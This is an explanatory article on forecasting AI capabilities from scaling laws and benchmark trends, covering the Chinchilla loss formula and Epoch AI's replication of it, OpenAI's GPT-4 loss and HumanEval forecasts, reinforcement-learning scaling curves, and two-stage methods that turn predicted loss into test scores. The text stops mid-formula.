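# Forecasting AI capabilities from scaling curves and benchmark trends

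## What the curves plot and what they are used to predict

Forecasting AI capabilities from scaling curves and benchmark trends means measuring how AI systems have improved so far, fitting a curve to the measurements, and extending it beyond the data. This is possible because in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, errors shrink along a smooth line over wide ranges as models get bigger and learn from more data. Developers extend that line to decide what to build. Outsiders mostly lack the data to do this, so they extend the trend in published test scores by release date instead. These are different kinds of forecast, though people often quote them as if they were the same.

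### Loss, compute and scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", a decent model might assign "Paris" a probability of 0.8. If the next word is "Paris", the model's error on that word is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. A worse model that assigned "Paris" only 0.1 would have an error of about 2.3. *Loss*, which statisticians call cross-entropy, is the average of this error over a large body of held-out text (text kept out of training), so a lower loss means better predictions.

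The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in that vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. This number depends on the vocabulary, so comparing losses from two laboratories means little unless both split text into tokens in the same way.

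*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the network, which training sets. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes, and a simple rule gives it to a fair approximation. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

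compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the sizes and training tokens of the large models of the time alongside those of its new model, Chinchilla. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
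|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The rule gives only a rough figure; Hoffmann and colleagues' own count for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³. Chinchilla beat the other three models in the table across a large range of tests, including MT-NLG, which used nearly 50% more compute. Performance also depends on how a developer divides compute between model size and data, so a forecast that starts from compute alone has to assume that developers divide it sensibly.

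A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks, and the *benchmark score* is the share of them that a model gets right. Every score should be reported with its *chance level*, the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. An image classifier that guesses among 1,000 kinds of object is wrong 99.9% of the time and has a loss of about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers stayed near that level until they had roughly 25 training pictures of each kind.

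What a benchmark score means depends partly on what guessing would score. MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, gives four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and that several leading models scored over 86% by 2024. (The report comes from RAND, an American research organisation; language models drafted most of the text and staff checked it.) GPT-3's score was about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

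### Why the lines are straight

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for multiplying by equal factors, rather than adding equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Forecasters like such axes because two common kinds of growth appear on them as straight lines, which are easy to extend.

The first is the *power law*, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another: y = a·x^(−b). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log x, so the curve is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. The power laws fitted to loss are very reliable, but they fall very slowly. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided that data and training time are not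 the bottleneck. When compute is allocated as well as possible, the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

The second is *exponential* growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Here log y = log a + k·t, so plotting y against time gives a straight line when only the *vertical* axis is logarithmic. The standard example is the compute behind leading models, which Sarma and colleagues estimate has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling about every five to six months.

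If loss is a power law in compute, and compute grows exponentially with time, then loss falls exponentially with time. With an exponent of 0.050 and fourfold growth in compute a year, loss falls by about 7% a year. This decline depends on the growth in compute. If developers stopped increasing training compute, the curve of loss against date would flatten, but the curve of loss against compute would not change.

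A short stretch of almost any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes, so a straight line over one or two factors of ten is weak evidence of a power law. A loss curve must also flatten eventually, because even a perfect model could not predict everything people write. Fitted formulas account for this with a minimum called the *irreducible loss*. Hestness and colleagues sketch the full curve as a flat stretch where the model is guessing, a long straight slope, and a second flat stretch where only irreducible error remains.

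Test scores fit neither pattern, because they cannot pass 100%. The usual choice for them is the *logistic curve*, an S shape. Its defining property is that the odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) multiply by the same factor with each equal step. Suppose that the odds triple every year, starting from one right answer for every nine wrong. The scores then run 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 96%. The yearly gains are 15, 25, 25, 15 and 6 points. Someone watching the raw score would report an acceleration and later a slowdown, though the underlying improvement never changed pace. (On a multiple-choice test the S rises from the chance level instead of from zero.)

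### Three kinds of curve

*Loss against compute* curves come from designed experiments in which one team trains many models with the same recipe, varies only the scale, and fits a line. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They extrapolated to Gopher's compute budget and concluded that the best model for that budget would be about four times smaller than Gopher and trained on about four times as much data. They then trained Chinchilla to test this. Forecasts of this kind are the best controlled in the field, but they are also the furthest from what users care about, because people don't choose a model for its loss.

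A plot of benchmark score against compute or loss is closer to how people use models. Each benchmark has its own curve, and the slope depends partly on how the answers are scored. Hestness and colleagues scored the same family of image classifiers in two ways as the amount of data grew. The error fell with an exponent of −0.309 when only the first guess counted, and −0.488 when any of five guesses could be right. Any single rate of improvement on a skill therefore depends partly on the scoring method, which forecasters usually don't state.

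*Score against calendar date* is an observed trend rather than an experiment. Each point is a different product, often from a different company, with its own data, training methods and test software. The date is a proxy for everything that changed between releases. Anyone can draw the curve from public results, and the research organisations Epoch AI and METR do so systematically. METR replaces the test score with a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. However, the curve does not show why the results changed. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolating it assumes continuity, and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

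The three kinds came into use roughly in that order. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The slopes were much shallower than theory predicted, and better architectures lowered the error without changing the slope. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended the finding to transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice in 2022, recommending that size and data grow in equal proportion. Their work is the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers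 now often exceed that ratio on purpose because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. After 2024 attention moved to trends over time, as developers put more effort into reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems and learns to work at length before it answers. This training aims for correct answers rather than lower next-word loss, so a curve of loss against compute misses much of what it adds. Leading developers also did not publish their compute figures, so outsiders had only scores and dates to work with.

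The lines are still empirical, as they were in 2017. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) lists why loss falls as a power law among the open questions. Without an explanation, forecasters have no independent way to say where a line should stop.

### From compute to a date

A complete forecast uses compute to predict loss, loss to predict benchmark scores, and scores to predict what real work AI can do, and then puts a date on it. Hardly anyone carries out every step, but most claims about future AI depend on all of them.

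The link from compute to loss is the strongest, but the curve is so shallow that a small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in the estimated compute needed to reach a given loss. On Kaplan and colleagues' slope, a 5% error in predicted loss is equivalent to an error of about 2.7 times in compute, or about eight months if compute grows fourfold a year.

A forecast that converts loss into a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's chance level, scoring method and ceiling. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, in which case the score overstates the model's skill and the error carries over into the next step of the forecast.

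The evidence is thinnest for predicting real work from benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear how the things researchers can measure, loss and benchmark scores, relate to general intelligence. They also distinguish three events that forecasts tend to conflate: a system with some capability exists, people deploy it widely, and the effects show up in the economy. Productivity gains from the electrification of American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

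The date when models will reach a given score depends on how fast compute grows and methods improve, which depends on money, chips and research as much as on neural networks. A forecaster who extends a trend of scores against dates implicitly assumes that all of these factors will keep changing at their past rates.

### Who uses the forecasts

Developers have the most direct need for these predictions. They usually know in advance how many chips they will have and for how long, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once. Developers therefore train several small models and extrapolate from them to choose the large model's size. The curves also help reveal faults in training. When Hestness and colleagues' language models deviated from the power law on larger data sets, the researchers retuned the training in response, and larger batches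 and learning rates usually closed much of the gap.

Investors and governments instead want to know what systems will be able to do, and when. Sarma and colleagues advise them to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around, which seems right given how weak the later links in the forecasts are.

Regulators have gone furthest in the European Union. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the rules then defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times Chinchilla's total. The threshold uses compute as a stand-in for capability, but in the table above, the model with the most compute was not the best. The code's signatories have also discussed how to estimate when models might reach more dangerous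 levels of capability, according to CADE's meeting report, *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. One proposal was to combine the companies' separate estimates into a single estimate for the industry.

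## Fitting a loss curve and extending it to a larger training run

To predict the loss of a very large training run, developers train a range of much smaller models, fit a formula to their losses, and put the large run's model size and amount of data into the formula. Researchers call the smaller models a *scaling ladder*.

### The formula and how to fit it

Most researchers use the formula from the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues:

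L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.34, for example, doubling the parameters cuts the first term by 21%. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so doubling both parameters and tokens takes four times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier formula combined the two terms differently and had no E, so it implied that loss would eventually fall to zero.

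The ladder has to vary N and D separately. If every small model had 20 tokens per parameter, the two penalties would always shrink together, and the fit could not separate their contributions to the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size on several different amounts of data. They also trained many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was about 1/190 of Gopher's.

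Each model also needs its own tuning. One important setting is the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over the run, following a planned schedule. In the Chinchilla experiments, models ended up noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual run. A researcher therefore can't train one long run and treat the loss at the halfway mark as the loss of a run half as long.

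Fitting means finding the five numbers (E, A, B, α and β) that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses using the *Huber loss*, an error measure that squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. The best five numbers can't be solved for directly, so an optimiser starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Because the optimiser can get stuck, they ran it from 4,500 different guesses and kept the best result.

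Before trusting the fit, a forecaster should fit the formula without the largest runs and compare its predictions with those runs. A formula can match small runs closely and still miss larger ones, which this check can reveal. Hoffmann and colleagues used this check to choose their error measure. When they gave outliers more weight, the fit followed the smallest runs too closely and predicted the larger held-out runs poorly.

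Their published numbers are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these give:

- size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If compute increases tenfold, N and D each grow by √10, or about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. Their penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to about 1.86. This cuts the part of the loss that training can remove by 29%, but the total loss by less than 4%.

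The same formula also gives the best way to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Minimising L while holding 6ND fixed makes the best model size grow as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). At the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens reduce the loss by the same amount. But under the formula published with Chinchilla, 1% more parameters would lower the model's loss by about 0.00028 and 1% more tokens by about 0.00046, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained for longer. For Gopher's budget, the formula put the best size at 40 billion parameters, whereas reading the lowest losses directly off the training curves gave 67 billion. This mismatch suggested that something was wrong with the fit.

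### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of the method. OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, in which C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. Compute is the only variable, so the small models have to follow the same training recipe as the large one. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. It measured loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

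OpenAI also forecast performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that measures skill more directly than loss does. A model's *pass rate* on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and found that this average, with its sign reversed, fell roughly as a power of compute. Suppose the figure is 2.3, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10%, and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate then rises to 32% after the first increase and 56% after the second. A power law in the logarithm can describe a pass rate that climbs quickly and then levels off as it approaches 100%.

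This forecast used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the team registered it before training finished. They excluded the 15 hardest problems, because a problem that small models never solve has no measurable pass rate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is odd because the small models had the most successes there on which to base a forecast.

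The *Hindsight Neglect* task showed the limits of this approach. It tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome happened to suggest the opposite. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have meant predicting that GPT-4 would do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presented this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

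I think the loss forecast is strong evidence that a careful developer can predict the loss of its own next run. It is weaker evidence for anyone else, because the report omits the model's size, compute and data, and gives no number for the forecast's accuracy, only a description and a plot.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about model size

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra compute mainly on model size because, in their fit, the best size grows with compute C as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.50. Both teams had fitted their own data well, so a curve can fit its data well and still give the wrong exponent.

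Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all models and taken losses from partway through training, when the learning rate was still too high. This inflated the losses of short runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann's team also tested both rules at 10²¹ FLOP. They trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters following Kaplan's rule and one of 2.80 billion following their own, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

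Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found another cause in how the teams counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and these lists together are called the *embedding*. Kaplan's team left the embedding out of its parameter count, while Hoffmann's team included it. This makes little difference for a large model, but with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the embedding has 25.7 million parameters, about half the total in a 50-million-parameter model.

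Leaving the embedding out of the parameter count changes the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. In Pearce and Song's model, the embedding grows only as the cube root of the other parameters. In small models, where the embedding dominates, total size grows as the cube root of the non-embedding count that Kaplan's team used, so the size penalty falls with exponent α/3 instead of α. The exponent for best model size becomes β/(α/3 + β), which is 0.71 with the published Chinchilla exponents, compared with 0.45 for large models. To check this explanation, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models, with sizes from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion to match Kaplan's range. Fitting these as Kaplan's team did gave an exponent close to their 0.73, even though the data came from Chinchilla's law.

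Kaplan's exponent described small models reasonably well, given how his team counted parameters, but failed when developers applied it to much larger ones. A forecaster can check for this problem by fitting the small, middle and large runs separately. When Hoffmann and colleagues did this, the slopes differed, which suggests that their straight line may also overestimate the best model size at very large compute budgets.

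### How the irreducible loss controls a long forecast

Researchers estimate E from how quickly the gains shrink, because they can't measure it directly. Suppose three models, each four times larger than the last and all with ample data, have losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4. The gains are 0.4 and 0.2. If each gain continues to be half the one before, the remaining gains (0.1, 0.05 and so on) add up to 0.2, and the floor is 2.2. But if the middle loss was really 2.61, the gains are 0.39 and 0.21, and the same reasoning puts the floor at 2.155, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement moves the estimate by 0.045.

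The Chinchilla formula had this problem on a large scale. Epoch AI's replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), rebuilt the data from a published scatter plot, using each run's position to recover its size and compute, and its colour to recover its loss to within about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to 240 runs gave quite different numbers: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

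The original fit had two faults. The published exponents were rounded too heavily. Writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the original team averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the total so small that the optimiser stopped before the fit was finished. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the team reported a range of just 0.454 to 0.455 for the best-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

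The table shows the results of using each set of numbers. The last column gives the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.83 if N and D grow by the same factor, as a multiple of Chinchilla's compute.

| Fit | E | Loss at Chinchilla's scale | Loss at ten times the compute | Compute needed for 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 44 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 28 times |
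| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 1.97 | 1.92 | about 1.3 million times |

With the published numbers, a model of about 460 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens would reach the target, while with the replication's numbers it would take about 80 trillion parameters and 1,600 trillion tokens. Yet the two fits differ by only about 3% in the loss they predict at ten times Chinchilla's compute. Because the curve is so flat, small errors in the fit change the predicted loss of a planned run fairly little, but they greatly change the estimated compute needed to reach a chosen loss. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the loss of a planned run. Forecasting when AI will reach some level involves the second kind of estimate, so it is more sensitive to these errors.

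These data can't determine how much compute it would take to reach a loss of 1.83. That target is a harsh example, since it lies only 0.013 above the replication's estimate of the floor, E, which has a standard error of 0.03. Raising E by one standard error puts the target out of reach, while lowering it by one and leaving the other numbers alone cuts the requirement to roughly 1,500 times Chinchilla's compute. The choice of data matters as much. Besiroglu and colleagues had dropped five unusual runs with very little data for their model size. When they put these back, E rose to 1.89, so no amount of compute would reach 1.83.

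The replication relies on points read off a picture, and Shape of Code's blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports errors in how the team extracted them. Still, the new fit resolves the mismatch over model size. It implies that 1% more parameters and 1% more data would help Chinchilla almost equally, so about 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best split, as the other Chinchilla methods had suggested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the original advice holds up when researchers perturb the analysis. This makes sense because E is the same however one splits the budget, so it drops out of the calculation of the best split. A scaling law can therefore be reliable for splitting a budget even if it is wrong about how large a budget one needs. Even the best split becomes less certain for larger training runs, and above 10²⁶ FLOP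 the replication is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### How far small models can take a forecast

Loss-curve fits can be ambiguous even without a coding mistake like Chinchilla's. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four real scaling ladders, including Epoch's reconstruction. They then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well, and extended all of the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

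Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, and on the ladder from Meta's Llama 3 a coarse set of starting guesses beat a finer one. Better optimisation would not remove all of it, though, because on an artificial ladder Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible error and still disagreed by a factor of 75 in compute. They propose an algorithm that repeatedly divides the space of possible parameters, discards regions that cannot contain a good fit, and returns the full range of predictions from the good fits that remain. A forecast should give this range, because a single curve does not show it.

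A close overall fit does little to ensure accurate extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival that couples model size and data, as Kaplan's did. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error on the most distant held-out runs was about three times its error within the fitted range. The rival roughly halved the error within that range, but its error on the distant runs was only slightly lower (2.32, against 2.46 for Chinchilla). When the formulas were fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, the Chinchilla formula's error on the distant runs was four times larger again, while the rival's stayed low. The choice of training runs can therefore affect extrapolation as much as the choice of formula.

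*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains why fits to narrow ladders are unreliable. Over a small range of sizes, power laws with slightly different exponents have almost the same shape, so small amounts of noise determine which one fits best. Zhao and Ren therefore work first with the differences between successive losses, as in the example above with losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4, because E cancels out. They report an average error of 5.89% on held-out models from Pythia, a public family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 10.22% on the versions trained on deduplicated data.

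Noise from poor tuning can be worse than any of this. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. With 4 combinations of training settings per size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one, but it predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Sixteen random tries would therefore all miss that range about 27% of the time at the smaller size, and less than 1% of the time at the larger. If a team tries the same small number of combinations at every size, its small models will look worse than they should, and it will overestimate how much scale helps.

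Thorough tuning is practical at this size, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. But it doesn't make long forecasts reliable. Although the laws held up over about a factor of ten in model size, when Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of runs, the estimates of E varied wildly and the curves diverged at larger sizes. Uncertainty about E also affected their comparison of two network designs that differ in where they place a normalisation step. In the extrapolated curves, the design that did worse at every tested size eventually overtook the other if each had its own E, but never did if they shared one. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they based their choice of design on the range they had tested.

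### Reinforcement learning needs its own curve

All of these curves describe *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning training relies on *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers. The Chinchilla formula does not apply to it, because the training objective is different and the model generates its own training data. Much of the compute goes into producing attempts, so C ≈ 6ND no longer gives the total compute. The natural measure of progress is the pass rate on held-out problems, which starts at the pretrained model's level and cannot exceed 100%.

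Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. A and B are unrelated to the Chinchilla constants. If a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 70%, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, it reaches 50% after 10,000 GPU-hours and about 66% after 100,000.

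The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling on the pass rate, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. A recipe that leads early can therefore have a lower ceiling and fall behind later. In the longest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters gave good predictions of the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

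That is an extrapolation by a factor of two, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4's loss, and it continued a single run instead of moving from small models to a large one. The held-out problems also came from the same source as the training problems, so the curve is weak evidence about other skills. The ceiling A causes the same problem here as E does in pretraining, because a fit made before the curve has visibly started to bend can't reliably determine where it will level off. For example, compare the curve above with one that has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 12,500 GPU-hours. The two differ by about a third of a percentage point after 2,500 GPU-hours, which ordinary noise would hide, but by 8 points after 100,000.

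## Turning a predicted loss into a predicted benchmark score

Forecasters usually turn a predicted loss into a test score by fitting a second curve that relates the two. This works well on some tests and badly on others, and researchers disagree about which is typical.

### The two-stage method

Average loss on web text reflects many things unrelated to a particular test, so many forecasters use *task loss*, the model's loss on the test's correct answers. They give the model a question followed by the correct answer, add up its loss over the answer alone, and divide by the answer's length so that long answers don't count for more.

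Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predict task loss from model size and training data with the Chinchilla formula, fitted separately for each test. They then convert the predicted loss L into a score with a logistic curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here a is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. At very low loss the score approaches b, and at very high loss it approaches b + a, which should be close to the chance level. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between these two values, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

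Their ladder had 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used it to predict the scores of two much larger models from the openly released OLMo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train those two. The first stage has only 16 data points per test, one for each small model. The second has about 1,400 because it can also include copies of the models saved during training (*checkpoints*), which fall on the same curve as the finished models.

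HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description from four options, makes a good example. The published fits are:

L = 0.50 + 11.23/N^0.20 + 60.37/D^0.26

accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73 / (1 + e^(−12.74(L − 0.77)))

The smaller OLMo model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.121 and its data penalty is 0.032, so the predicted loss is 0.653 and the predicted score is about 86%. Based on the errors that Bhagia and colleagues report, the real model scored about 82%, and their own forecast was within 1.2 points of that. Much of the gap between 86% and 82% probably comes from rounding in the published numbers. Changing the first exponent from 0.20 to 0.195, which rounds to the same figure, raises the predicted loss by about 0.014 and lowers the predicted score by about 2 points.

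The effect of an error in the predicted loss on the predicted score depends on where the model is on the loss-to-score curve. The table shows how the predicted HellaSwag score changes when the predicted loss is 0.02 too low.

| True loss | Predicted loss | True score | Predicted score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.18 | 26.3% | 26.4% | 0.1 |
| 0.77 | 0.75 | 62.5% | 67.1% | 4.6 |
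| 0.52 | 0.50 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 0.6 |

At the flat lower end of the curve, an error in the predicted loss does no harm to the forecast of a weak model's score. But weak models' scores provide very little evidence of where the curve will start to climb.

The ladder's forecasts for MMLU were off by 0.6 and 0.3 points for the two large models. They were within about 2 points on three more of the eight tests, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, where they were 10 to 11 points too low. The first stage had overestimated the loss on that test by 7% and 9%. These are good results given that the larger OLMo model used about 200 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder. The ladder can't shrink much further without losing accuracy, though. When Bhagia and colleagues cut its compute from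 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

These forecasts apply to a format that suits small models, in which the model's answer is whichever option's text has the lowest loss. In the other common format, the model reads all the options and names a letter. Models guess at random in that format until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of small models shows no trend to fit. Bhagia and colleagues instead fitted the second curve to the large models' own checkpoints. Their MMLU forecasts were then within 0.4 points, but they needed checkpoints from about halfway through the smaller model's training and a quarter of the way through the larger one's. By then, a developer has already spent much of the training budget that the forecast was supposed to help plan.

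### How wrong answers break the link

The loss on a question depends only on the probability that the model gives the right answer, but getting a multiple-choice question right also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how this weakens the link between compute and score. They took five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and calculated for each question how closely the result followed training compute. A correlation of 1 means that the result always improves with compute, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. On ARC-Challenge, the link weakened as they turned probabilities into a score:

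1. They started with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write. On about 90% of questions, this had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
2. They turned the logarithm back into a probability. This leaves the order of the models unchanged, so a correlation based on rank stays the same.
3. They kept only the options listed in the question and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. The result now depends on the wrong options too, and only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
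4. They marked the question right if the correct option had the highest probability and wrong otherwise, which weakened the correlation further.

Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 0.40 but gives one tempting wrong answer 0.55. Its loss on the question is lower (0.92 instead of 1.20), but it gets the question wrong.

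Unlike ordinary random errors, such shifts don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them is close in probability to the right answer, so the effect depends on the probabilities for each question. A forecaster who knows only the average probability of the wrong answers can't work out the score. The Brier score grades all of the model's probabilities instead of just its top choice, but using it in place of accuracy doesn't help, because it also depends on how probability is divided among the wrong answers.

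The two-stage method probably works as often as it does because, among models trained in the same way, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, so the fitted curve can account for the typical relationship between them. Schaeffer and colleagues did find this tendency, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong answer to each question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends accurately.

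Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing task loss with a measure that includes the wrong answers. As expected, this made the second stage more accurate, cutting its average relative error from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the complete forecasts got worse, with the average error for the smaller OLMo model rising from 3.6 to 5.3 points, because the new measure varies very little between models. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to a score of 83%, so a tiny error in the first stage becomes a large one in the second.

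### Predicting the score directly from compute

A forecaster can also leave out loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fitted scores directly to compute. They first correct the score for guessing:

Q = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

They then fit a power law to its logarithm:

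−ln Q = A / C^α

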